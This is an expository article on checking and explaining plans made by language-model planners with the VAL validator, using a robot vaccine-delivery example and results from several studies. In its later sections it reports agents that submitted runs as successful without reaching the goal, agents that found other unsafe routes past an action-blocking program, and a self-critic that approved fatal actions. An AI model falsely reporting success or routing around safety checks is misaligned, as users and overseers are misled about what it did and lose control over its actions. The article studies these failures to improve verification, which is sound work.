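- No-door plan: "Step 3, walking into the clinic, fails because the clinic door is closed. It is closed at the start, and no earlier step opens it."
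- Box-first plan: "Step 3, opening the clinic door, fails because the robot's hand is full. The robot filled it at step 2 by picking up the box."

The repair depends on what happened to the fact. If it was never true, the plan lacks a step. If an earlier step removed it, reordering the steps may be enough.

A plan can also run to the end and miss the goal. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) tells its users whether each incorrect plan failed because of an unmet precondition or an unmet goal. Explanations of unmet preconditions are probably the ones to get right first. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues asked four language models for complete plans for solvable tasks, between 46% and 64% of the plans contained an impossible action, depending on the prompt. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Only 2.5% to 9% of all plans ran to the end without reaching the goal. The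 models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are old and had no training for long reasoning, so the proportions may differ for current systems.

Some tasks also have rules about what happens along the way. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) shows three failed plans for one puzzle in which an agent moves between rooms. OpenAI's o3 had the agent pick up a box that it wasn't facing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had it drop an object in front of a door, where there was no free space. Both are ordinary failed preconditions. DeepSeek's R1 ignored a rule that a purple box had to be in a certain room at some point after the agent had visited another room. No single step breaks a rule like that, so the explanation has to name the rule and report that the plan ended without satisfying it.

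#### VAL's repair advice

VAL's repair advice lists the false parts of a failed precondition. Howey and colleagues also define it for conditions that contain "if" or "not". VAL treats "if X then Y" as "not X, or Y". If a condition requires that X and Y not both be true, VAL advises making at least one of them false. Applying these rules recursively to a failed precondition always produces a finite, non-empty list of facts to change.

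For the no-door plan, the advice is to make sure the clinic door is open before step 3. A language model can follow this advice by inserting the missing action just before the robot walks through, when the robot is already holding the box. The result is the box-first plan, which is also invalid even though the advice was correct. An explanation based on this advice can therefore include the claim that step 3 would be possible if the door were open, but not the claim that the plan would then work.

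*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) describes the same thing happening in a plan for the Beagle 2 lander. The lander's arm was to photograph a rock from close by and then examine it under a microscope. VAL reported that the microscope would be neither in focus nor in position. By then the tool could also add an action when there was only one sensible choice, so it added one to focus the microscope and another to move the arm to the rock. After a second round of repairs, the arm movement overlapped with the photograph, which required the arm to stay still for 130 seconds. The plan passed only after the tool moved the photograph 99 seconds earlier and delayed the arm movement, and everything that depended on it, by 66 seconds.

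The tool is designed not to run all these rounds by itself, so that a person can accept or reject each repair. The sequence of repairs is itself useful for an explanation. For example, someone who asks why the photograph comes so early can learn that it would otherwise conflict with the arm movement.

### The plan that passes

The language model proposes the door-first plan on its third attempt. The trace has eleven precondition tests and one goal test, and all of them pass.

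| Test | Needed by | Fact | Supplied by | Threatened by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1: move to the storeroom | The robot is in the office | Start | – |
| 2 | Step 1 | The office–storeroom door is open | Start | – |
| 3 | Step 2: open the clinic door | The robot is in the storeroom | Step 1 | Step 4 |
| 4 | Step 2 | The hand is empty | Start | Step 3 |
| 5 | Step 3: pick up the box | The robot is in the storeroom | Step 1 | Step 4 |
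| 6 | Step 3 | The box is in the storeroom | Start | – |
| 7 | Step 3 | The hand is empty | Start | – |
| 8 | Step 4: move to the clinic | The robot is in the storeroom | Step 1 | – |
| 9 | Step 4 | The clinic door is open | Step 2 | – |
| 10 | Step 5: put down the box | The robot is in the clinic | Step 4 | – |
| 11 | Step 5 | The robot is holding the box | Step 3 | – |
| 12 | Goal | The box is in the clinic | Step 5 | – |

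Five of the twelve facts come straight from the starting state, so the explanation depends on a correct description of that state. In the Beagle 2 case, VAL rejected the repaired plan when the battery started close to its minimum charge.

Suppose a user asks, "Why open the door before taking the box?" The question is about the order of steps 2 and 3. A chain of links from step 2 to step 3 would mean that opening the door supplies something the pick-up needs. There isn't one, because everything step 3 needs comes from step 1 or the start. But step 3 threatens the link in test 4, which carries the empty hand from the start to step 2. A threatening step has to come before the supplier or after the user of the fact. Nothing can come before the start, so the pick-up comes after the door. Test 9 adds why the robot opens the door at all. The answer is:

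> The robot needs an empty hand to open the clinic door, and picking up the box would fill that hand. The door has to be open for the robot to get into the clinic.

If there had been neither a chain of links nor a threat, the truthful answer would have been that the trace contains no reason for the order.

The answer avoids the word "must" because the longer plan, in which the robot puts the box down to open the door, is also valid. "Must" would be accurate only if the plan had to consist of exactly these five actions. A validator can test all 120 orders of these actions and confirm that only the door-first plan is valid.

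#### Choosing among true answers

Even in this short plan, three chains of links connect the first move to the goal. Going to the storeroom lets the robot open the clinic door, pick up the box, and walk on into the clinic. All three are true answers to "Why does the robot go to the storeroom?", but most people would want the one about the box.

A single step in a large plan can have thousands of correct explanations. Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on a plan for using a smartphone, with 47 steps counting both single actions and the larger tasks they belong to. The program had two seconds per step to find as many explanations as it could, and it found between 1 and 8,147, with an average of 961. The number can grow exponentially with a step's distance from the goal, because each link on the way may branch.

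*PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that describes plans in English, with five levels of explanation. The lowest level lists the actions without reasons, and the highest includes every link. When a user asks why the robot went to the kitchen, the program first prompts the user to specify which trip. It then answers that the robot went there to check the kitchen, find one person, locate another and move from the kitchen to the desk. The robot must be in the kitchen before it can leave for the desk, but that isn't a reason for going to the kitchen.

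Seegebarth and colleagues describe a similar case in which the program explains that the user needs to send a picture because the goal is to have it attached to an e-mail. Their remedy is to let the designer define broader facts, such as that someone has received the picture, and to phrase the explanation in those terms. They also suggest considering an explanation's length and which actions the user already knows. They did not test which explanations people prefer.

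### Used steps and necessary steps

Test 9 shows that the plan uses step 2, but a causal link can't in general establish whether the plan would fail without that step.

Suppose the robot opens the clinic door twice in a row. The action model allows this because the robot only needs to have an empty hand and be beside the door. Under the supplier rule, a fact's supplier is the latest step that makes it true, so the link to step 4 now starts at the second opening, even though that opening changed nothing. "The robot opens the door a second time so that it can walk through" would correctly report the link, but the robot could skip that action. Fink and Yang give the example of someone who pours hot water into a cup and then microwaves the cup. By their definition, the microwave supplies the hot water, although the water was already hot.

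Crediting the step that first made the fact true would not solve the problem. The first opening would then have the link, but the robot could skip it too, as long as it kept the other.

#### Removing steps

Deleting a step and running the validator again directly tests whether the plan needs that step. Fink and Yang call a step *well-justified* if the plan stops working without it. Testing every step of the door-first plan takes five checks, and the loop has already run one of them. Deleting step 2 leaves the no-door plan, which VAL rejected. The log therefore supports the stronger claim that this plan would fail if the robot didn't open the clinic door.

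A plan can pass this test at every step and still contain a group of steps that could be removed together. Fink and Yang describe someone who fills a cup with water, empties it, fills it again and puts it in a microwave. The person has to empty the cup to refill it, and has to refill it because it is now empty, but could have skipped both steps.

The robot's detour, picking up the box and putting it down again before opening the clinic door, has the same flaw. Removing any single action breaks the plan. Without the first pick-up, the robot has nothing to put down, and without the put-down, its hand is too full to open the door. An explanation could therefore truthfully include the claim that the robot puts the box down to free its hand for the door, and that the plan would fail if it didn't. Yet removing both the first pick-up and the put-down leaves the door-first plan, which still works.

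Fink and Yang call a plan *perfectly justified* if removing any group of its steps would make it invalid. A plan with $n$ steps has $2^n - 1$ possible groups, which is 31 for five steps and more than a billion for thirty. Finding a perfectly justified version of a plan is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every plan as plans get longer.

Fink and Yang offer a quicker test that catches many of these groups of unneeded steps. It deletes one step, then keeps deleting steps that have become impossible until all the remaining steps can run. If they still reach the goal, the plan didn't need the deleted steps. In the robot's detour, deleting the first pick-up makes the put-down impossible, and the rest of the plan works without them. Simplifying a plan of $n$ steps this way takes on the order of $(P+E)\,n^2$ operations, where $P$ and $E$ are the total numbers of preconditions and effects.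 Fink and Yang claim only that the result is close to perfect.

Sometimes the links are enough to show that every step is necessary. In the door-first plan, every fact that a step supplies was false at the start, and only one step makes it true. Getting the box into the clinic requires step 5, which requires steps 3 and 4, and step 4 requires steps 1 and 2. So no step can be removed, either alone or together with others.

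#### Explanations as proofs

Seegebarth and colleagues turn this working back from the goal into a formal proof. They write $\mathrm{Nec}(s)$ for "step $s$ is necessary" and derive it from the links by two rules:

$$\mathrm{link}(s, g, \text{goal}) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Nec}(s)$$

$$\mathrm{link}(s, p, s') \wedge \mathrm{Nec}(s') \Rightarrow \mathrm{Nec}(s)$$

A step is necessary if it supplies part of the goal or a fact that another necessary step needs. For example, step 5 is necessary because it puts the box in the clinic, which is part of the goal. Step 4 is necessary because it gets the robot to the clinic for step 5, and step 2 is necessary because it opens the clinic door for step 4. Further rules cover steps that are part of a larger task, such as pressing "send" to send a picture. The proof that a step is necessary is also its explanation, so anyone can check every line against the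 plan.

They call a step "necessary" if the plan would no longer work without it, but their two rules prove only that the step contributes to the goal through an unbroken chain of links. If the robot opens the door twice, the rules derive $\mathrm{Nec}$ for whichever opening has the link, although the plan would work without that opening. The step's contribution is still worth telling a user about, as long as the explanation is worded "the plan uses this step to..." and not "the plan needs this step".

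They also point out that a step one plan can't do without may be missing from another plan for the same task. Every plan for the vaccine delivery has to open the clinic door, because the door starts closed and there is no other way in. But showing this takes an argument about the action model or a search through the alternative plans, because the trace of one plan doesn't establish what every plan must do.

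### From links to sentences

Ordinary programs do everything up to this point, and they output a list of entries such as "step 2 → clinic door open → step 4". Turning these entries into English can introduce errors that the validator, VAL, will not catch because it checks only plans.

Fixed templates keep this risk small. For PlanVerb, a designer labels each action with a verb, a subject and phrases such as "from the office" and "to the storeroom". The program fills in the names, conjugates the verb and joins the parts with stock phrases like "which will allow" or "so". If a user asks why the robot picked up some paper, the program generates an explanation that this will let the robot put the paper on the office shelf later. Mantenoglou and colleagues use templates to describe puzzles to language models, with one phrase per fact and fixed wording for logical terms such as "and" and "always".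 Their templates turn "Reach a red ball" into a statement that there is a ball *v* for which two conditions are both true: *v* is red, and you are in front of it. This wording is accurate but would be tiring to read for more than a page or so.

People can use explanations written from templates. Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two descriptions of the same robot plan and asked why it included certain actions. More than 80% answered correctly with the description that included reasons, compared with about half with a plain list of steps. Since that description stated the reasons outright, the result mainly shows that people can find them in template prose. It also condensed the plan, which may have helped.

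Templates can be wrong too. If a designer swaps the labels for "from" and "to", every sentence about moving will be false. But the mistake will be the same every time, so reading a few sample sentences should be enough to find it.

Sentences based on a validation trace should also be in the present or future tense, because the plan may not have been carried out yet. PlanVerb can use the past tense, as in "the robot opened the door", because it is connected to a system that tracks the robot's progress.

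A language model can turn the same entries into much better English by combining sentences, leaving out the obvious and answering in the user's own terms. However, its errors may differ from one explanation to the next, so reading a few samples doesn't guarantee that the rest are correct. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 translate PDDL files into English task descriptions and compared the results with the files by hand, but they did not rule out remaining errors.

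### Checking the wording against the trace

Suppose a language model rewrites the answer about the door as: "The robot has to open the clinic door first, because picking up the box fills its hand. It can then walk straight into the clinic, and the vaccine stays cold." This reads well but has three faults. To find them, a checking program needs to split the text into separate claims and look for a trace entry that supports each one.

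| Claim in the text | Supporting entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the box fills the hand | The effects of step 3 | Keep |
| An open door lets the robot into the clinic | Test 9 | Keep |
| The robot has to open the door first | Test 4 and its threat support the order in this plan, but not "has to" | Weaken |
| The vaccine stays cold | None | Delete |

The remaining fault is an omission. The text never mentions that opening the door takes an empty hand, which is the fact that makes the full hand matter. Looking up each sentence in the trace would not reveal this, so the program has to check in both directions. Let $E$ be the entries selected for the answer, $R$ everything in the record, including the action model and the links, and $C(T)$ the claims in the text $T$. The text passes if

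$$C(T) \subseteq R \quad \text{and} \quad E \subseteq C(T)$$

or in words, if every claim has an entry and every selected entry appears in the text.

Short phrases in an explanation can make claims that need their own checks. "So that" requires a link in the trace, "would fail without" requires a test with the step removed, and "the only way" requires evidence about every possible plan. A phrase like "the robot realized" makes a claim about how the system arrived at the plan, which the trace does not record.

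The weak point is extracting $C(T)$, since understanding free-form English usually takes another language model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for explanations of how an AI model behaves. It prompts a language model to break a draft answer into separately testable claims and to plan tests that could prove each claim false as well as support it. The language model may run up to three tests per claim, for example by changing the situation and checking whether the behavior changes. In a planning loop, the corresponding test for "the plan needs this step" is to delete the step and run VAL.

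The same instructions let the language model decide which claims are substantial enough to test, and even that a draft contains none, so a false claim can pass untested. A stricter design would require the checking program to account for every sentence and reject any it can't match. It would also hide the selected entries from the language model that extracts the claims, so that the model can't attribute them to a text that omits them. If a rewritten answer still fails after a few attempts, the system can print the template version.

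Some omissions are acceptable. Seegebarth and colleagues suggest skipping steps that a user knows well, such as how to switch on a phone's camera. They concede that this technically breaks the proof, but a user who knows the domain may be able to fill the gap. A reader can't correct a claim added by the language model in the same way, because nothing in the text distinguishes it from the other claims.

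## What checkers report in working systems, and what the loops gain

The explanations of the vaccine delivery drew on a full trace, which recorded every test and the state before each step. Checkers in working systems often give the language model much less, because their builders wanted a prompt that would improve the plan. A typical message lists only what went wrong. What a system can truthfully tell a user depends on which facts its checker returns.

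### Failed preconditions and missed goals

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 plan household chores for a one-armed robot and parcel deliveries by truck and plane. GPT-4 had also drafted the action models, and people who knew PDDL had corrected them. VAL checked each plan and returned the unmet preconditions or goal conditions. GPT-4 translated these into English, and the translation went back into the planning dialogue.

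The system can use this output to show a user which fact is missing for a step, or which part of the goal the plan leaves undone. It should take that claim from VAL's entry, not from GPT-4's translation of it.

VAL wasn't given everything the users asked for. Guan and colleagues deliberately included household instructions that specified an order, such as bringing a fork before a plate, even though the facts in the action model couldn't express it. GPT-4's plans all followed the requested order, even when they had other faults. If one of these plans passed VAL, the system could cite the list of actions to show that the fork comes first, but it couldn't truthfully say that VAL had confirmed the order.

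A checker can also work while the agent is acting. In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested this with a simulated household agent and with Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm. The language model proposes a step, and a program compares the step's preconditions with the current state of the environment. If a precondition fails, the next prompt can include the reason, for example that the agent has no free hand to grab an object. When Spot was preparing for a run, such messages led it to stand up before walking.

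Since these checks happen during the task, the system can explain a failure in the past tense: "I couldn't pick up the cup because my hand was full." But passing a check doesn't guarantee that the action had the intended result. Raman and colleagues assume that every skill succeeds once its preconditions hold, so the record would not show a cup slipping from the gripper.

The larger gap is that the program tested preconditions, not whether each plan would accomplish the chore, which human raters judged. In the simulation, the version with the best ratings produced plans that could run from start to finish 96.3% of the time, but the raters judged only 49.6% of its plans correct. On Spot, the figures were 100% and 50%. Telling a user that every step was possible would therefore be accurate for nearly all these plans, but telling them that the chore was done might be wrong for about half. The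 correctness figures are rough because the raters often disagreed with one another.

### Broken constraints in travel plans

Critics that check travel plans return a list of broken rules. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) built critics for TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip requests with data on flights, restaurants and lodging. Some critics checked the plan against the user's requirements, such as budget and room type, and others checked it for common sense, such as whether the restaurants varied. Each critic either passed the plan or described a fault. The critics for cost, lodging and plan details missing from the data found faults most often.

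A user can learn from this output that an itinerary is over budget, but not what a particular stop is for, because the output contains no causal links. The objection in the Myrtle Beach example that a breakfast is "invalid or not in the data" doesn't establish which is true, so an explanation has to keep the "or". A restaurant missing from the data may still exist in the real town.

The lodging in that example is called "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". Pratt Institute is in Brooklyn, hundreds of miles from Myrtle Beach, but the critics flagged only the minimum stay. If the minimum stay had been shorter, the system could have told the user that the room met the stay rule in the database, but not that it was near the beach.

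The failure of the box-first plan rules out only that plan, but some objections rule out other plans too. Gundawar and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles studio with a seven-night minimum, chosen for a five-night stay. The system can tell the user that no itinerary with that stay can use the studio, and a version of their loop removes it from later prompts for this reason.

The same study included a task in which the traveler wants to meet as many friends as possible. The critic checked whether each planned meeting was feasible, given where the traveler was and when the friend was free. A pass shows that the traveler can keep every appointment, but not that the schedule includes as many friends as possible.

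### Requests that no plan can meet

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, use a language model to turn a travel request into formal constraints and a logic solver to find a plan that satisfies them. The solver is complete, so if the constraints capture the request correctly, it can show when the request is impossible, which a run of rejected plans can't do. It can then identify an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that can't all hold together.

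Suppose the vaccine delivery has four requirements:

- A: The robot leaves no earlier than 9:00.
- B: The trip takes at least 15 minutes.
- C: The box arrives by 9:10.
- D: A nurse who goes off duty at 9:12 receives the box in person.

The first three form a core, since the box can't arrive before 9:15. In symbols, if $C$ is the set of all constraints, a core is a subset $U$ for which

$$U \subseteq C \quad \text{and} \quad \text{no plan satisfies every constraint in } U$$

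The system can truthfully tell the user that A, B and C conflict, but not yet that a later deadline would solve the problem. If C moves to 9:20, the nurse will still have left before the box arrives, because A, B and D form another core. Letting the robot leave at 8:50 would resolve both conflicts.

A core can also contain constraints that have nothing to do with the conflict. For example, the full set of four requirements is a core, although D isn't needed for the conflict among the other three. To report that every listed requirement contributes, the system needs a *minimal* core, in which removing any single constraint leaves a set that some plan can satisfy. It can test whether a core is minimal by removing each constraint in turn and rerunning the solver.

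Hao and colleagues' system also suggests changes to impossible requests. It modified and solved 81.6% of these requests in one dataset and 91.7% in another. A plan for the modified request is better evidence than the core alone, because it shows that the change is enough to make the request solvable.

### What the loops gained

The early results are now dated. In tests reported by Kambhampati and colleagues, a 2023 language model with feedback from VAL reached 82% in Blocks World and 70% in Logistics, a parcel-delivery task, but only about 10% in Blocks World with disguised names. Guan and colleagues' loop, with at most eight rounds of feedback per task, raised GPT-4's success rate from 15% to 48% on 27 household tasks and from 0% to 33% on 21 Logistics tasks. A conventional planner using the same action models solved 95% of the household tasks and 100% of the Logistics tasks.

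On 180 TravelPlanner requests, the first travel loop raised the success rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0% to 5% and that of GPT-4-Turbo from 4.4% to 20.6%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 2.8% with only the common-sense critics, 1.6% with only the critics for the user's requirements, and 1.1% with only the format critics. A plan that passes one group of critics may still break rules that another group checks, so an explanation should name the groups that checked the plan.

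Gundawar and colleagues then tested three newer language models on four kinds of task. The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved alone and within ten rounds of the loop.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner itineraries | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
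| Meetings with friends | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every overall score rose, but the loop still failed on nearly all of the hardest trips. On 200 ten-city trips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 correct plans to 15, GPT-4o went from none to 6, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at none. The loop helped more with the 100 hardest meeting tasks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 11 correct plans to 32. GPT-4o's jump across all trips looks odd because it started below the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some of that gain may have come from fixing the format of its answers.

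The comparison also gives the loop ten attempts, while the language model on its own gets one. Part of the gain therefore comes from having more candidates and a critic that recognizes a good one. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for several calendar solutions at a time, its success after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. The higher rate helps the user, but it doesn't show that the language model learned anything from the objections.

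Where a solver can handle the problem, it does much better than a language model working alone or in a loop. Hao and colleagues report 93.9% on TravelPlanner with a solver, compared with 10% for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, working alone. The best loop in the table reached 25%. The studies used different language models and may have used different sets of requests, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

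### Whether the reasons help

If the gain came only from repeated attempts, "no, try again" would work as well as a detailed objection. Raman and colleagues compared messages with different amounts of detail. They counted an error as resolved if the agent got past the failed step before meeting another error.

| Message after a failed step | Errors resolved in simulation | Plans judged correct in simulation | Plans judged correct on Spot |
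|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the task failed | 191 of 744 (26%) | 41.1% | 18.3% |
| The action and object that failed | 217 of 653 (33%) | 42.2% | 20.0% |
| The cause | 214 of 506 (42%) | 42.6% | 31.7% |
| The cause, with three worked examples | 396 of 621 (64%) | 47.0% | 45.0% |

Telling the simulated agent the cause of a failure clearly helped it get past the failure. This hardly changed the share of plans that people judged correct, probably because a message about a full hand has little to do with whether the plan completes the chore. The difference on Spot is larger but comes from only six tasks in two rooms. The worked examples also helped, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of stating the cause.

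Gundawar and colleagues ran a similar test on calendar scheduling with GPT-4o-mini. Bare rejection consistently did worse than full feedback over 50 rounds, while giving only the first objection did about as well as giving them all. In another experiment, putting earlier failed plans into the prompt improved the results, but adding the critics' objections to those plans made no significant difference. Explanations may therefore matter less when the prompt already includes the model's failed plans.

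The language model may also fail to use the verifier's explanations of why a plan failed. Guan and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated the same plan after VAL's feedback, or introduced new errors while fixing old ones.

Detailed objections therefore help somewhat, but the benefit levels off quickly. They matter more for the explanation than for the next attempt, so the system can put one objection in the prompt and keep the full list for the user.

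### Agents against hidden action models

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested language models without an external critic. Their October 2026 study has 50 tasks, including assigning hospital beds and moving traffic between servers, and ten of the tasks are impossible. The models received English descriptions, while VAL checked every action against a PDDL description that the models couldn't see. The study compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash across 1,800 runs.

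In the offline version, the language model had to write a complete plan. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, or 78%. In the online version, an agent took one action at a time and could ask for the current state at any point, but one impossible action ended the run. The best result was 16 of 40, or 40%, also with GPT-4o. With only 40 solvable tasks, these figures are uncertain, with ranges of 65% to 90% offline and 25% to 55% online.

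The online version is no harder in principle, because an agent could write the whole plan as it would offline and then carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think agents probably did worse online because they committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, and rarely checked the state. Only 7.3% of actions came after a fresh check. If such an agent had explained that "the bed is clean, so I am moving the patient", the part about the bed would usually have been a prediction, even though the agent could have checked.

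The results also give an estimate of how often agents falsely claimed success. An agent normally ended a run by submitting it, which counted as claiming to have reached the goal. With ReAct, a common design in which the language model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, 33% of runs on solvable tasks contained no impossible action, but only 23% succeeded. Almost none ran out of time, so in roughly one run in ten the agent stopped without reaching the goal, presumably claiming success in most cases. A validator's goal test would have caught every such claim.

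The language models were worse at recognizing impossible tasks, which they did in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%). More than half of the offline successes came from one task in which a robot could never pick anything up. But the models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs, so in this test their claims of impossibility were rare and usually correct. Such a claim is still a language model's judgment, with no core or completed search to support it.

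### Self-critique

A language model that could check its own plans would spare people the work of writing an action model, but early tests went badly. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color. It was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Its results got worse when it criticized and revised its own answers, because it passed over correct colorings and ended with wrong ones.

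Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with their online agents. A critic, which was a second call to the same language model, reviewed each proposed action using the agent's history and no tools. Success did not improve for any of the four models. Impossible actions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's rejections also used up the agents' limited calls, so 15% of runs ran out of time, up from 0.6%.

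An action could go ahead only if the critic approved it, so the critic had approved each of those fatal actions. Its instructions were to analyze whether the move was safe and valid. In about two-thirds of the runs, an explanation based on its verdict would have assured the user that the action was valid just before the action proved impossible.

The comparison with external checkers is indirect because the loops in the table above worked on other tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which self-critique made plans worse and sound external checkers improved them. They recommend placing a validator in front of the agent, so that an impossible action produces an error message instead of ending the run. It is not yet known whether agents would recover after such a message.

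### Whether better planners still need a check

All these experiments used language models that were old by October 2026. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models not trained for long reasoning because the prompting methods they tested were designed for such models. They cite work from 2024 in which reasoning models planned markedly better but remained unreliable on larger problems and problems with disguised names. There, o1-preview recognized 27% of impossible Blocks World tasks as impossible. In 2025, the reasoning models o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still missed preconditions in their failed puzzle plans. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better than any of these, so the low scores here are a poor guide to how well those models plan.

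A better planner makes a check less useful for catching errors. If 99 plans in 100 are valid, a pass removes only a small doubt. For a cheap and reversible task, that may not justify the work of writing an action model. Long plans are a different matter, because small error rates add up. If a language model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a plan of $n$ steps has no mistakes is

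$$0.999^n$$

This is 94% for 63 steps, the length of the longest task in the October 2026 test, and 37% for 1,000 steps. Few users would read 1,000 steps to find the mistake.

The check can also help explain plans even when the planner makes no mistakes. The trace of a valid plan shows what each step supplies to the others. If the planner succeeds on its first attempt, the log contains no rejected candidates, so the system can't use it to answer "why not take the box first?" But the system can write out the box-first plan itself and run the validator on it.

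Rejections, on the other hand, become harder to interpret. Let $g$ be the share of proposed plans that would really work, and $f$ the share of those that the checker wrongly rejects, for example because someone left an effect out of the action model. If the checker rejects every plan that wouldn't work, the share of its rejections that are mistaken is

$$\frac{gf}{gf + (1-g)}$$

If $f$ is 2%, about 1% of rejections are mistaken when the planner's plans work 40% of the time, and 66% are mistaken when they work 99% of the time, even though the checker is the same. In the second case, "This plan won't work because the robot's hand is full" would be wrong more often than right as a claim about the real robot. The system could still truthfully say that the plan conflicts with the action model, and someone should check both.

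## What a passed check leaves out

Suppose the robot exactly follows the door-first plan that passed VAL's check. It opens the clinic door, takes the box from a refrigerated shelf in the storeroom, and puts it down on the clinic floor ten minutes later. The clinic opens an hour after that, and by then the vaccine has spoiled. VAL's result was still correct, because the goal only required the box to be in the clinic. The action model didn't include temperature, so none of VAL's twelve tests could fail because of it.

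*Verification coverage* is the share of what matters for a plan's success that the checks actually test. If $M$ is the set of requirements that matter and $T$ is the set that the checks test, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M|}$$

Soundness is separate from coverage because it concerns only the requirements in $T$, however few there are. A checker with no requirements passes every plan and is still sound, because it has none for a plan to violate. A programmer can make an unsound checker sound by correcting its code, but coverage rises only when someone adds a requirement.

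The fraction of requirements that a check covers depends on how they are counted. Suppose the delivery has five requirements: the robot can carry out every step, the box ends up in the clinic, the vaccine stays cold, a nurse knows that it has arrived, and the box doesn't block the doorway. VAL tests the first two, so coverage is 40%. But the first requirement combines eleven separate precondition tests. Counting those individually gives 12 requirements out of 15, or 80%, for the same check. Neither figure reflects how much each requirement matters, and both are correct only if the list is complete. Asking whether the check covers a particular requirement is more useful than quoting a percentage.

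Low coverage is a practical problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behavior in agents built on language models. In one study, a program blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carried out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has repeated that study, so the figures may not hold elsewhere, but they show that checking single actions may establish little about a whole task.

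### Where requirements escape

A check can pass a plan that differs from the one the user reads, because a language model can change the plan while translating it into the checker's format. Suppose the user reads a plan in English in which the robot picks up the box and then opens the clinic door. The language model swaps the two steps when it translates the plan into PDDL, perhaps because door-first plans are more common in its training data. VAL passes the translation, so the user gets an approval for a plan that would fail. Checking the translation's syntax, as Kambhampati and colleagues suggest, wouldn't catch the swap because both orders are well-formed. A safer design generates the English from the PDDL that VAL checked, so that the user reads the plan that passed.

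The action model can also lack an effect. Many clinic doors swing shut by themselves, but nothing in the robot's action model closes a door, so an open door stays open in every state that VAL calculates. In the real building, the robot opens the door and turns to pick up the box, and the door closes behind it. The robot is now at a closed door with its hand full, although the trace shows the door open at step 4.

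Adding the missing effect fixes this case, but other things could still go wrong. The door might be locked or its handle broken, the box might have frozen to the shelf, or a trolley might be in the way. Nobody can write down every condition on which the success of a real action depends, a difficulty that John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the *qualification problem*. People who write action models usually leave out unlikely obstacles and assume that they are absent. That is reasonable, since a robot that had to rule out every obstacle could never act, but a passed check relies on this assumption without testing it.

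Starting facts can be wrong from the beginning or go out of date. An inventory system records at 8:00 that the box is in the storeroom, a nurse takes it to another building at 8:30, and at 9:00 VAL passes the door-first plan because it relies on the 8:00 entry. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes a more dangerous case from the American missile-warning system. An operator mistakenly mounted a training tape, which simulated a full-scale Soviet attack, on a backup computer. When the main computer developed a problem, the backup automatically took over, and people briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack. A program would raise this false alarm even if it processed the tape correctly.

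In the vaccine delivery, a false pass can happen only if the starting state lists a fact that is false in the building. Leaving out a true fact can make VAL reject a good plan, but it can't make VAL pass a bad one, because all the robot's preconditions and its goal require facts to be true. The door-first plan relies on four listed facts, and a robot with a camera could check each of them again just before it matters. Preconditions that contain "not" are riskier because VAL treats missing facts as false. If moving requires that the floor is not wet, and nobody has recorded a spill, VAL will count the floor as dry.

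The goal may also be narrower than the wish behind it. The goal test passes even if the robot leaves the box behind a chair in the clinic's waiting room, where no nurse will look. Smith describes how such gaps build up as a wish passes from person to person. In his example, the people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defense, and the Defense Department takes a strong defense to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four. At the clinic, a doctor wants to vaccinate forty children on Monday, a manager asks for a box of vaccine, and whoever writes the PDDL sets the goal that the box is in the clinic. Each step is a sensible interpretation of the one before, yet the robot can meet the final goal without any child being vaccinated.

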